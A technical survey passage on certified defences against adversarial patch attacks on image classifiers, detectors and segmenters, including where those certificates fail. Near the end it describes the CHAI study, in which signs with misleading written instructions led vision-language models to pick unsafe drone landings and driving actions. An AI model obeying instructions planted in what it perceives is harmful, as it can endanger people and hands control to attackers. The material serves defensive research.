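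CrossCert gave an "unwavering" guarantee, meaning the same label and no warning, for up to 44.68% of ImageNet images. That share can't exceed what the weaker of its two defences, usually the vote, certifies. It certified detection for 64.8% of ImageNet images, fewer than ViP, and is slower because it has to run both defences.

### HiCert and images whose copies disagree

PatchGuard++, PatchCensor and ViP cannot certify an image if the network mislabels even one of its masked copies. Suppose the network labels a clean 50 km/h sign correctly, but labels it 100 km/h when one particular mask is applied. An attacker who places a patch under that mask may be able to make the network label the unmasked image and all the other copies 100 km/h as well. The labels would then all match, so the defence would give no warning.

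Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, noticed that networks tend to have relatively low confidence in these wrong labels. Their defence, HiCert, uses a confidence threshold τ. Let c(x ⊙ m) be the network's confidence in the label it gives a masked copy. HiCert certifies a clean image if

c(x ⊙ m) < τ for every m in M with F(x ⊙ m) ≠ y.

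In use, it warns if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image, or gets the same label with confidence below τ.

The proof again depends on the masked copy in which the patch is hidden, because the attacker can't affect that copy's label or confidence. If the copy has the true label, it disagrees with the attacker's wrong answer and causes a warning. If it has a wrong label, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below τ. The copy then causes a warning either because its label differs from the attacker's answer or, if the two match, because its confidence is low.

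With τ at 0, HiCert is the same as the simple agreement check. With τ at 1, it certifies every image but also warns on every image, so the warnings are useless. A high certified accuracy therefore has to be read together with the false-alarm rate. The table gives results for ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, using a transformer with 82.5% clean accuracy when warnings are ignored. The last two columns follow from Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of the clean images.

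| Defence | Certified accuracy | Correctly classified clean images that trigger a warning | All clean images that trigger a warning | Clean images with the right label and no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 24% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 35% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 57% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 86% | 13.7% |

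Zhou and colleagues report that HiCert with τ at 0.9 reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 points, from 9.1 for ViP (83.7% clean, 74.6% certified). At that setting, HiCert warns on 86% of clean images. If false alarms counted as errors, as they did for Minority Reports, its clean accuracy would be 13.7%. A threshold of 0.5 is easier to justify, since it certifies 8.6 points more than simple agreement and raises the share of images with a warning from 24% to 35%.

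The additional warnings remove errors. Among clean images that trigger no warning, 91.3% have the right label under the simple agreement check and 97.5% under HiCert with τ at 0.8. HiCert can also certify images that the network misclassifies even without a patch. Of 8,751 such ImageNet images, the simple agreement check could certify only one, while HiCert with τ at 0.8 certified about two thirds. For the images it certifies, HiCert warns on the clean version and on any harmful patched version.

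Zhou and colleagues also attacked the defences with real patches. On ImageNet, their attack evaded the simple check on almost every image without a certificate, so most of those images really were vulnerable. On German road signs, it succeeded on more than a quarter of the uncertified images. Images that HiCert couldn't certify even with τ at 0.9 often contained two objects, so a mask over one left the network confident about the other.

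### Can an attacker exploit the warnings?

Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can force Minority Reports to abstain every time. The same objection applies to the other detection defences, except on images with an unwavering certificate. A patch that would have fooled the undefended model now triggers a warning, and a weaker patch may too, because it only has to change the label of one masked copy. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* similarly criticises certified detection for relying too often on whatever fallback the system has.

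Defenders of the approach reply that a warning is better than an undetected error. Xiang and Mittal give the example of a car that alerts the driver and hands back control. Huang and colleagues also argue that a driving assistant should tell the driver when it can't handle a situation. In the HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues describe a security checkpoint where staff inspect the people or items that trigger a warning and let the others through with less scrutiny.

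Relying on a fallback after a warning works if the fallback is safe, available in time and able to handle as many warnings as an attacker can cause. A checkpoint with enough staff may meet these conditions, because a person with a suspicious sticker is only inspected more closely. A car with an attentive driver may also meet them at low speed.

The objection holds if the fallback is harmful or the attacker mainly wants to disrupt the service. One sticker on a motorway sign could make every passing driverless car slow down or stop, which could cause a collision even if no car misread the sign. A driver who has stopped paying attention may need several seconds to take over, and the car may have passed the sign by then.

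False alarms matter even without an attacker. At a checkpoint that scans 1,000 items an hour, warning rates like those on ImageNet would send about 240 items to staff under simple agreement and 570 under HiCert with τ at 0.8. If nearly all of these are false alarms, staff may start to ignore the warnings. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several pictures of an item before deciding, since similar images often differ in whether they trigger a warning. But their proof covers each picture separately, so a rule that overrides some warnings would need its own proof.

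### Why a patched image fails PatchCleanser's test

Standard certificates start from a clean, labelled image, but a camera's image of a sign has no label and may already contain a patch. The user needs a proof that the defence returned the same label it would have given the clean image.

Such a proof is possible because the patch relation is symmetric. If x′ differs from x only inside one patch region, then restoring the original pixels there turns x′ back into x. The clean image x is therefore one of the images an attacker could produce by patching x′. If a defender can prove that no further patch would change the defended model's label for x′, then x must get the same label.

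PatchCleanser's own test can't provide this proof for a successfully patched image. Without the true label, the test has to compare every two-mask copy with the model's label for the unmasked input:

F(x′ ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = F(x′) for every m₀ and m₁ in M.

Suppose the clean image x passed the test with label y, and the patch changed the model's answer, so F(x′) ≠ y. Using the mask that hides the patch as both m₀ and m₁ produces a copy with label y, which differs from F(x′), so the test fails. The disagreement that certified detection relies on therefore prevents x′ from being certified. PatchCleanser still recovers the right label, but the user has no proof that it is right. Requiring agreement under more masks doesn't help, because the label of this copy would still differ from F(x′).

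Voting defences can certify a patched image if the winning label's lead is still large enough after the patch changes some votes. But they have lower clean accuracy on ImageNet than masking defences.

### How MRCert uses up to four masks

MRCert, a defence by Zhou and colleagues, avoids the problem by treating inputs that appear clean differently from inputs that appear patched. It chooses a label in four steps:

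1. If every two-mask copy has the same label as the unmasked input, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a one-mask copy that keeps its label whichever two masks it adds, and returns that copy's label.
3. If there is none, it looks for a two-mask copy that keeps its label whichever two further masks it adds, and returns that copy's label.
4. If that also fails, it returns the label of the unmasked input.

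A label from the first step is certified if every copy of the image with three masks also has that label. Patched images usually get their label from the second step. That label is certified if at least one copy with one mask keeps its label under any three further masks, for four in total.

Suppose mask a produces such a copy, with label y. The certificate must cover every image that differs from the input by one more patch, and some mask b hides that new patch. With a and b in place, the new image is identical to the input with the same two masks. Its label is therefore y and stays y under any two further masks.

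MRCert therefore returns y for the new image, whichever step it uses. The first step can return only y, because the copy with masks a and b is among those that must agree. Any copy that passes the second or third step must keep its label when a and b are added, so that label is also y. MRCert never reaches the fourth step, because the copy with a and b passes the third. This argument also covers the original clean image, so MRCert would label it y too.

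Zhou and colleagues also identify clean images for which MRCert is guaranteed to give every patched version both the right label and a certificate. They call this round-trip certification, and it requires every four-mask copy of the clean image to be labelled correctly. The table gives their results on ImageNet. The voting defence is the one used in CrossCert.

| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy on clean images | Round-trip certified accuracy |
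|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 pixels | voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 pixels | voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

Zhou and colleagues then attacked 500 ImageNet photographs. With 16-pixel patches, the undefended network misclassified 427 of them. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of those 427, and PatchCURE certified none. Zhou and colleagues call this percentage adversarial certified accuracy. With 32-pixel patches, the network misclassified all 500, and MRCert's adversarial certified accuracy was 24.8%.

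These two percentages come from one attack, which targeted the network without accounting for MRCert's recovery steps. A better attack might lower them. The round-trip figures are guarantees for the test set, so no 32-pixel patch can push the share of test images given a correct, certified label below 15.6%. The 16-pixel guarantee of 38.7% is higher than the attack figure of 35.1% only because it counts all images, while the attack figure excludes those on which the attack failed. Across all 500 attacked photographs, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 44.2%.

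MRCert provides these certificates but recovers fewer labels than PatchCURE. On the photographs with 32-pixel patches, MRCert returned the right label for 49.0%, while PatchCURE did so for 62.2%. A system that always has to act on a label might do better with PatchCURE, while one that can treat uncertified labels more cautiously might benefit from MRCert.

Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one RTX 3090 GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That is similar to the 38 to 40 hours Zhou and colleagues report for PatchCleanser, because MRCert applies its masks inside the network, as PatchCURE does. This speed is still too slow for a car that has to react to each camera frame. Larger patches are also a problem, because round-trip certification requires the same condition as protecting PatchCURE against two patches, and PatchCURE couldn't certify any image against two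 patches 48 pixels wide.

A run-time certificate shows that the model gives the input the same label it would give the clean image, though that label may be wrong. The certificate also assumes that every input is either clean or carries one patch no larger than the stated size. The proof doesn't cover an input with two patches, so its label may differ from the clean image's. If a poster covers the whole sign, no mask is large enough to hide it, so all the masked copies may get the poster's label and MRCert could certify it.

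## Do patch certificates extend to detection, segmentation and multi-label tasks?

Patch certificates exist for all three tasks, but most do not guarantee that the whole output is correct. An object detector returns a list of labelled boxes, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a multi-label classifier lists everything it recognises in the image. This gives an attacker more ways to do harm. A patch might make the model miss a pedestrian, detect one that is not there, or label part of a road as pavement, while the rest of the output stays correct.

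Researchers extend patch certificates to these tasks by certifying smaller pieces of the output, such as one object, one pixel or one label. They do this because PatchCleanser, which checks whether masked copies of an image get the same label, can't be applied directly. A detector's boxes tend to shift when a mask covers part of an object, so two masked copies may produce different boxes even without a patch. A segmentation model would also have to label the pixels under the mask.

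### Noticing that an object has disappeared

Xiang and Mittal (2021) produced the first patch certificates for object detectors with *DetectorGuard*. They focused on hiding attacks, arguing that a car can still stop if its detector mislabels another car as a pedestrian, but may hit a car that the detector misses.

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside BagNet, a network with small receptive fields. It slides a window over BagNet's grid of local features, scores each window for every type of object, and marks the places where the combined score for any type is high. If a large cluster of marks lies outside all of the ordinary detector's boxes, DetectorGuard raises an alert. Otherwise it returns the boxes unchanged.

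The proof relies on the fact that a hiding patch can at worst reduce the local scores within its reach to zero, because DetectorGuard replaces negative scores with zero. To certify an object that the detector finds in the clean image, the defender sets those scores to zero for each patch position in turn. If a cluster of marks always remains inside the object's true box, every attack leads either to an alert or to a box that overlaps the object, possibly with the wrong label.

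When the detector finds an object that BagNet misses, DetectorGuard accepts the detector's output, which keeps performance on clean images high. With the detector YOLOv4, average precision fell by less than one percentage point on three datasets, and 1.6% to 4.0% of clean images caused a false alert. But the same rule lets through objects that aren't there, because a box with no marks inside it doesn't cause an alert.

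### Blanking out one side of the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for alerts and certified the object's label too. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector on two copies of the image, each with a different side of the line blanked out, for a total of 120 masked copies. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two copies hides the patch completely. Unlike a covering mask set, these masks don't depend on the patch's size or shape, although the defender still has to specify both to compute a certificate.

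The copies usually contain many boxes for the same object, some of them around only part of it. ObjectSeeker has to merge these without letting the attacker delete the good ones. Let b be a box from a masked copy and d a box with the same label from the unmasked image. ObjectSeeker discards b as a duplicate if

|b ∩ d| / |b| > τ,

where |b| is the area of b, b ∩ d is the overlap, and τ is normally 0.6. It groups the remaining boxes that overlap heavily, replaces each group with its union, and adds the results to the boxes from the unmasked image.

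Suppose b comes from a copy that hides the patch, so the attacker can't change it. If b survives, the final box covers at least as much of the object as b does. If some box d eliminates b, then d must cover more than 60% of b. Let g be the object's true box. Only the part of b outside g, written b \ g, can fail to count towards the object, so d covers more than

(τ|b| − |b \ g|) / |g|

of the object. If b has an area of 60, of which 10 lies outside an object of area 100, this gives (36 − 10) / 100, or 26%. ObjectSeeker certifies the object if every patch position has a masked copy with a box for which this bound exceeds a threshold T.

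The table gives certified recall, the share of labelled objects that have a certificate, for a square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and KITTI contains driving scenes. Both defences use the detector YOLOR, set to find 80% of objects in clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% in clean COCO images. A "far" patch is more than a tenth of the image away from the object. T is 0, so any overlap with the object counts. Only ObjectSeeker guarantees the label.

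| Images | Defence | Patch far from object | Patch near object | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

The last column also applies to an attacker who can put the patch anywhere, since patches on the object are the hardest to defend against. Against this attacker, nearly nine in ten objects in driving scenes have no certificate. Some missing certificates are unavoidable because the patch can cover the whole object. About 47% of COCO objects and 10% of VOC objects are smaller than the patch.

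The other columns matter if the attacker can put a poster on a wall but can't attach anything to a pedestrian. On VOC, certified recall for patches away from the object barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, because the same masks could still cover the larger patch.

ObjectSeeker lowered YOLOR's average precision on clean VOC images only from 94.3% to 92.9%, but it needs a lot of computation. It processed 25 images per second with ten lines in each direction, smaller images and eight GPUs.

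### What a detector certificate leaves open

On KITTI, ObjectSeeker certified more objects against far patches (82.3%) than the detector was set to find in clean images (80%). This is possible because the certificate requires only some overlap between the predicted and true boxes, while a clean detection counts only if the overlap is more than half of their combined area. When Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues averaged certified recall over a range of required overlaps (T), it fell from 18.0% to about 4.4% for patches on VOC objects.

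Even a high T doesn't guarantee an accurate position, because a box around the entire image covers every object completely. An attacker could make the detector return such a box with the right label without violating the certificate. The researchers suggest that T = 0 may be enough for counting objects or recognising traffic signs, but that a robot steering between large obstacles may need a higher threshold. They also built a version that certifies the box's position by the same standard as a clean detection. It certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, but only against far patches.

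Neither defence certifies that a patch can't make the detector report an object that isn't there. ObjectSeeker may make this attack easier, because a false box that appears with high confidence in just one masked copy can reach the final output. Xiang and Mittal propose checking every box with a robust image classifier, but they describe this as an empirical defence, without a proof. A car could therefore brake hard for a nonexistent pedestrian even if its detector had a certificate for every real one in view.

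The main results also assume a single patch. In a trial on 200 VOC images with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, ObjectSeeker's measured certified recall was 5.1% for patches on the object. The researchers checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch positions, so the true certified recall on those images may be lower than 5.1% but can't be higher.

### Certifying individual pixels

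*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) presents Demasked Smoothing, a method that blanks out part of the image and uses an inpainting network to guess the missing part from the rest. It then runs an ordinary segmentation model on the completed image, repeats the process with different masks, and compares the labels at each pixel.

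Certified detection uses vertical strips as its covering mask set. The method returns the model's usual output and raises an alert at any pixel where a completed copy gives a different label. A pixel is certified if all the completed copies of the clean image agree with the model's output there. The proof is the same as for classifiers, because the inpainting network receives only the visible pixels.

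Certified recovery uses a majority vote instead. Yatsura and colleagues divide the image into columns as wide as the patch and make five copies, with each column visible in only one. A patch can overlap at most two columns, so it affects at most two copies. If a pixel gets the same label in all five copies of the clean image, it keeps that label in at least three under attack, which is enough to win the vote. However, each copy shows only about a fifth of the image, and the inpainting network has to predict the rest.

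They tested both forms on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 types of object and background. Against patches covering 1% of the image, detection certified the correct label for 63.6% of pixels. Segmentation quality on clean images didn't change, but about 20% of correctly labelled pixels caused a false alert. Recovery certified 46.2% of pixels against patches covering 0.5% of the image. It reduced segmentation quality from 53.1% to 24.9%, measured by mean intersection over union, which compares the predicted and true areas of each class.

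The pixel counts make the certificates look stronger than they are, because large areas such as sky, road and buildings contribute most of the pixels. Certifying the sky does little to help a system that needs to find a distant cyclist. When Yatsura and colleagues gave every class equal weight, the certified share was 32.6% for detection and 13.0% for recovery. They also point out that a patch can cover a small object completely, and then even a person couldn't segment it.

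Inpainting and the arrangement of the masks both affect segmentation quality. The researchers adapted derandomized smoothing, which shows the model one narrow band of an image at a time, and tested it on 200 images. Without inpainting, mean intersection over union was 0.4%. Filling in the rest of the image raised it to 9.1%, and spreading the visible columns across the image, as Demasked Smoothing does, raised it to 19.1%.

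### Several labels for one image

A multi-label classifier might label a street scene "person", "bicycle" and "dog" without locating any of them. *PatchDEMUX* treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each. The same masked copies of the image can be used for every label, so the network doesn't have to run again for each one.

Unlike the detector certificates, the resulting certificates cover false labels that a patch adds as well as true labels that it hides. Where the decision about a label has no certificate, PatchDEMUX counts the label as missed if it is present and as falsely reported if it is absent. These worst-case totals give lower bounds on recall, the share of present labels that the classifier reports, and precision, the share of reported labels that are right.

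These bounds are too pessimistic if the attacker has only one patch. Suppose none of the three labels in the street scene has a certificate. A patch at the lower left might hide both the dog and the bicycle, but only a patch near the top could hide the person. One patch can't be in both places, so at least one label survives and recall is at least one third. PatchDEMUX therefore counts how many labels a patch could hide at each position and uses the largest count. It does the same for the false labels a patch could add. PatchCleanser's proof allows this because, when a mask covers the patch, the proof requires correct answers only on the two-mask copies that include that mask.

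On clean images from MS-COCO, which has 80 labels, average precision was 91.1% without a defence and 85.3% with PatchDEMUX. Against patches covering about 2% of the image, certified average precision was 41.8%, or 44.9% with a bound that uses the fact that there is only one patch. At the setting that guarantees 50% recall, the one-patch bound raised guaranteed precision from 51.0% to 56.0%, so up to 44% of the reported labels could still be false. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 labels, clean average precision was 96.1% without the defence and 92.6% with it, and certified average precision was 56.0%.

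### Vision-language models and driving systems

Vision-language models answer questions about an image in ordinary text. Researchers have begun to study patch attacks on them, for example in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026). According to *InfraPatch* (2026), existing robustness evaluations typically use small changes to the whole image, optimise a complete image, or focus on one task. There seem to be no certified patch defences for these models yet. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) proposes a patch defence for vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements, but it doesn't appear to offer a certificate.

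Free-text answers are hard to certify because two differently worded answers can mean the same thing, so a simple check for agreement would reject many harmless differences. Certification is easier if the model has to choose from a fixed list of answers. The model then acts as an image classifier, and PatchCleanser's proof applies as long as the question stays fixed and the model always gives the same answer to the same image. Certifying an image would still require hundreds of runs of a large model, and the model's certified accuracy would have to be measured.

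The 2023 survey *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, counted 17 certified defences, of which 14 were for single-label classification, two for object detection and one for segmentation. It left open whether anyone could certify a complete system from camera to control. Besides detecting objects, a driving system has to track them, plan a route and control the car. The existing detector certificates would be a weak starting point. A guarantee that some box overlaps a pedestrian doesn't establish how far away the pedestrian is, so it can't show that the car will brake in time.

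## Which attacks fall outside the assumptions of a patch certificate?

A patch certificate usually covers one square patch up to a stated size, in an image whose other pixels are unchanged. When an attack breaks one of these assumptions, the model may still give the right answer, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Some recent attacks don't fit the description of a patch.

### How large a sticker does a certificate cover?

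Certificates give the patch size in pixels, but attackers print stickers in centimetres. If a road sign is S centimetres wide and takes up s pixels of the classifier's input, a patch p pixels wide corresponds to a sticker

p × S / s

centimetres wide. For a 75 cm sign that fills a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch is about 11 cm wide. If the sign fills only half the image's width, the same patch is about 21 cm wide. A looser crop therefore covers larger stickers, but it also makes the sign harder to certify. The sign is then only 112 pixels wide, and one of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks can hide more than half its width.

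An attacker has little reason to limit a patch to 11 cm wide. The smaller patches in the REAP road-sign tests were 10 inches (25 cm) wide. On a 75 cm sign that fills the image, such a patch would be 76 pixels wide and have more than five times the area of a 32-pixel patch. PatchCleanser can use larger masks to cover patches of that size, but it then certifies far fewer images.

The effect of distance depends on how the system prepares the image. If a detector finds the sign and software enlarges that part of the frame to 224 pixels, the sticker takes up the same share of the sign at every distance, and the 11 cm limit applies throughout the approach. If the classifier receives the whole camera frame, the sticker covers more pixels as the car gets closer. In a camera with a focal length of f pixels, a sticker of width P at distance d appears f × P / d pixels wide. With f at 1,000, a 20 cm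 sticker is 10 pixels wide at 20 metres and 32 pixels wide at 6.25 metres. Any closer, and a certificate for 32-pixel patches doesn't cover it. A 40 cm sticker reaches 32 pixels at 12.5 metres, when the car may still need to read the sign. A defender who certifies whole frames has to state both a sticker width and a minimum distance.

If a patch is larger than the masks were designed to cover, the proof fails at some positions, and at more of them as the patch grows. With PatchCleanser's 36 masks for 32-pixel patches, a 33-pixel patch still fits inside a mask at about 96% of its possible positions, a 40-pixel patch at about 66%, and a 64-pixel patch at close to zero. An attacker who knows the masks can choose one of the uncovered positions. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating patch size undermines robustness, and they assume that the defender has a conservative estimate.

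### Can a defence estimate the patch size itself?

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, tried to remove the need to know the patch size. Their method, IBCD, estimates the size from the attacked image. It starts with masks large enough to cover a patch occupying a quarter of the image and applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking. If at least one copy of the image with a single mask keeps the right label wherever a second mask is added, IBCD repeats the process with smaller masks. When no copy passes, it returns the previous mask size as its estimate, which an existing defence such as PatchCleanser then uses.

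The proof that IBCD's estimate of the patch size is large enough assumes that the patch misleads the model whenever any of its pixels is visible. An attacker doesn't have to make such a patch. If a patch loses its effect on the size search when a small mask covers its centre, IBCD accepts masks smaller than the patch, and PatchCleanser receives a mask set that doesn't cover the patch. The rest of the patch may still mislead the model in some of the masked copies.

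Estimating the patch size also adds nothing to the guarantee where the proof holds. IBCD uses its first and largest masks to determine the right label. That label is guaranteed to be correct only if the model correctly classifies the clean image under every pair of those masks. But PatchCleanser could then use the same masks to guarantee the label against any patch up to a quarter of the image, without estimating the size. Otherwise, IBCD may start its search from a wrong label.

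Yang and colleagues simulated a patch that misleads the model whenever any part of it is visible. On ImageNet they moved the masks 40 pixels at a time, because few images passed with one-pixel steps, which they describe as ideal. At 40 pixels, a mask set is sure to cover a patch only if the masks are at least 39 pixels wider than the patch. For 30-pixel patches, the average size estimate was 51 pixels, and using it instead of the true size lowered PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 57.9% to 53.3%. For 50-pixel patches, the average estimate was 85 pixels and accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.9%. For 70-pixel patches, the average estimate was 107 pixels and accuracy fell from 43.4% to 22.9%.

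The average estimates were always larger than the true patch size, which Yang and colleagues regard as a guarantee that the masks cover the patch. But the estimate for any one image can still be too small for the masks to cover its patch. An estimate made from an image that the attacker controls can't replace a size limit fixed in advance.

### Several patches and awkward shapes

Suppose an attacker puts two small stickers on opposite edges of a sign, too far apart for one mask to hide both. Every copy of the image with one mask applied then still shows at least one sticker. If the attacker can make all these copies agree on a wrong label, PatchCleanser returns that label after the first round, however small the stickers' combined area. The original certificate still holds if one mask can cover both stickers wherever the attacker can place them.

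Adding masks for two patches or for other patch shapes lowers certified accuracy by an amount that depends on the images. Xiang and colleagues tested 500 images from each of three collections, including ImageNette, which contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Images | One square, 1% of image | Any rectangle up to 1% | One square, 2% of image | Two squares, 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
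| ImageNette | 96.6% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 82.6% | 91.2% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet | 68.2% | 49.8% | 63.2% | 45.8% |

Certified accuracy fell least on ImageNette, probably because the model can tell its ten classes apart even when much of the object is hidden. Certifying against a third patch would be much harder. With the usual 36 windows, it would require masking up to six at once, which means about 2.4 million masked copies per image. Six windows can also hide almost half the picture.

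Six mask shapes are enough to cover the thousands of possible rectangles because the limit on area forces taller rectangles to be narrower. One percent of a 224 by 224 image is about 502 pixels. A rectangle up to 5 pixels high fits inside a strip of 5 by 224 pixels. A rectangle 6 to 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside a rectangle of 12 by 83. Xiang and colleagues continue in the same way until they reach vertical strips.

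This argument covers only upright rectangles. A strip of tape 3 pixels wide and 167 pixels long also covers 1% of the image, but if it runs diagonally, it spans about 120 pixels in each direction and fits inside none of the six shapes. Rotating a square sticker has a smaller effect. At 45 degrees, it spans 1.41 times its width, so a certificate for upright 32-pixel squares covers it only up to a width of about 23 pixels. On the 75 cm sign that fills the image, this lowers the limit from 11 cm to less than 8 cm. The defender can add diagonal masks, but each extra shape adds masked copies and more chances for the model to misclassify one.

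### When a patch changes pixels outside its border

A physical sticker is in the scene before the camera takes the picture, and several later steps can spread its effect beyond the pixels it covers.

Software that shrinks a photograph computes each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. Suppose a patch is 128 pixels wide in a photograph that the software shrinks from 896 to 224 pixels. The patch would become 32 pixels wide, but bicubic resizing, a common method, computes each new pixel from old pixels up to two new-pixel widths away, so the patch can affect a region 36 pixels wide.

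JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores rounded numbers that each describe a pattern across a whole block, so changing one pixel can alter all 64 in its block. A 32-pixel patch that doesn't line up with the blocks overlaps five of them in each direction, so its effect can spread across 40 pixels. Many files store colour at half the resolution, which makes each colour block cover 16 by 16 pixels of the image and lets the effect spread across 48. Video compression can spread it further, because it builds parts of each frame from earlier frames.

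A patch can change the pixels outside it by triggering the camera's automatic exposure. Suppose a camera keeps the average brightness of its images at 20% of the maximum. Changing a patch that covers 2% of the frame from black to white raises the average to 22%. The camera compensates with a shorter exposure, which makes everything outside the patch roughly 10% darker. A shiny sticker can also cause glare across the lens, and a raised one can cast a shadow on the rest of the sign. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which a scratch on the lens turns a bright light into a streak across the image.

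Cropping also lets a patch affect the rest of the image. If the patch shifts a detector's box by a few pixels, the software crops a slightly different part of the frame, and almost every pixel the classifier receives may change.

The order of these steps determines whether the proof still applies. Let T be all the processing that happens before the defence applies its masks, x the clean scene and x′ the scene with the patch. PatchCleanser's proof needs a mask m for which

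T(x′) ⊙ m = T(x) ⊙ m.

If T spreads the patch by a known number of pixels, the defender can compensate with larger masks. For example, the 36 masks would have to be 77 pixels wide instead of 64 to allow for the 48-pixel reach of JPEG colour blocks. If T changes the whole image, no useful mask can remove the patch's effect.

Processing after the masks causes no such problem, provided it treats identical inputs identically. Once a mask covers the patch, the clean and patched images are the same, and they stay the same through any later processing. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so this processing can count as part of the classifier. The defender should therefore apply the masks before any step that uses the whole image, such as adjusting its overall contrast or detecting and cropping a sign. Automatic exposure can't come after the masks because it happens while the camera takes the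 picture. To keep the proof valid, the defender would need a fixed exposure, or one set by a separate light sensor that the patch can't affect.

Defenders may not know what T contains. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, note that many cameras apply proprietary, black-box processing before the image reaches any recognition software. A defender can photograph a sign with and without a sticker and compare the pixels outside the sticker, but this shows only the effects of the stickers tested.

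### Misleading written signs

Vision-language models can read text in a scene, so an attacker can influence them with ordinary words. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs with misleading instructions on two such models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. In simulated or recorded scenes, the model had to choose a roof for a drone to land on, check whether a car seen from the air was a particular police car, or decide what a self-driving car should do. The paper also tested printed signs, photographed with the camera of a small robot car that had an obstacle in front of it.

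The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The results for the first three tasks come from images the researchers hadn't used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL2.5 without sign | InternVL2.5 with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Identifying a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
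| Driving decision | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside its path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In a further test, a simulated drone flew towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with the sign it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. In one of the robot-car trials, GPT-4o's written explanation included the risk of a collision, followed by the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe.

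These models are old, and newer ones may respond differently. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, also cautions that the attack isn't necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles. But the attack does show that a region of the image can be harmful without any unusual pixel pattern, because the model can read the words there correctly and wrongly follow them as instructions.

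Burbano and colleagues suggest that a provable defence may be possible, since a defence against patches could also hide all or part of a sign. PatchCleanser's proof would apply if the sign fitted inside a mask and the model chose from a fixed list of actions. But the defence can't distinguish a malicious sign from a genuine one. Suppose a road worker holds up a small stop sign on an otherwise clear road. When a mask covers the sign, the model outputs "proceed", and it does so wherever a second mask is added. PatchCleanser therefore returns "proceed", and the car doesn't stop for the road worker.

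A classifier that receives a close crop of the sign avoids this problem because it only has to name the sign, not decide whether to obey it. For a model that makes the driving decision, Burbano and colleagues argue that the defence has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation. They reject the simpler solution of ignoring all text because vehicles sometimes need to follow unexpected instructions from people on the road.

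### Repeating patterns and false distances

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. If the lenses are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, a point that shifts by q pixels between the images is at a distance of

f × B / q.

A repeating pattern makes it hard to tell which points in the two images match. With lenses 12 cm apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the images. If the car has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software might match each stripe with its neighbour, measure a shift of 4.4 or 12.4 pixels, and place the car about 19 or 7 metres away.

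Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found this weakness in conventional matching algorithms and in neural networks that estimate depth. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

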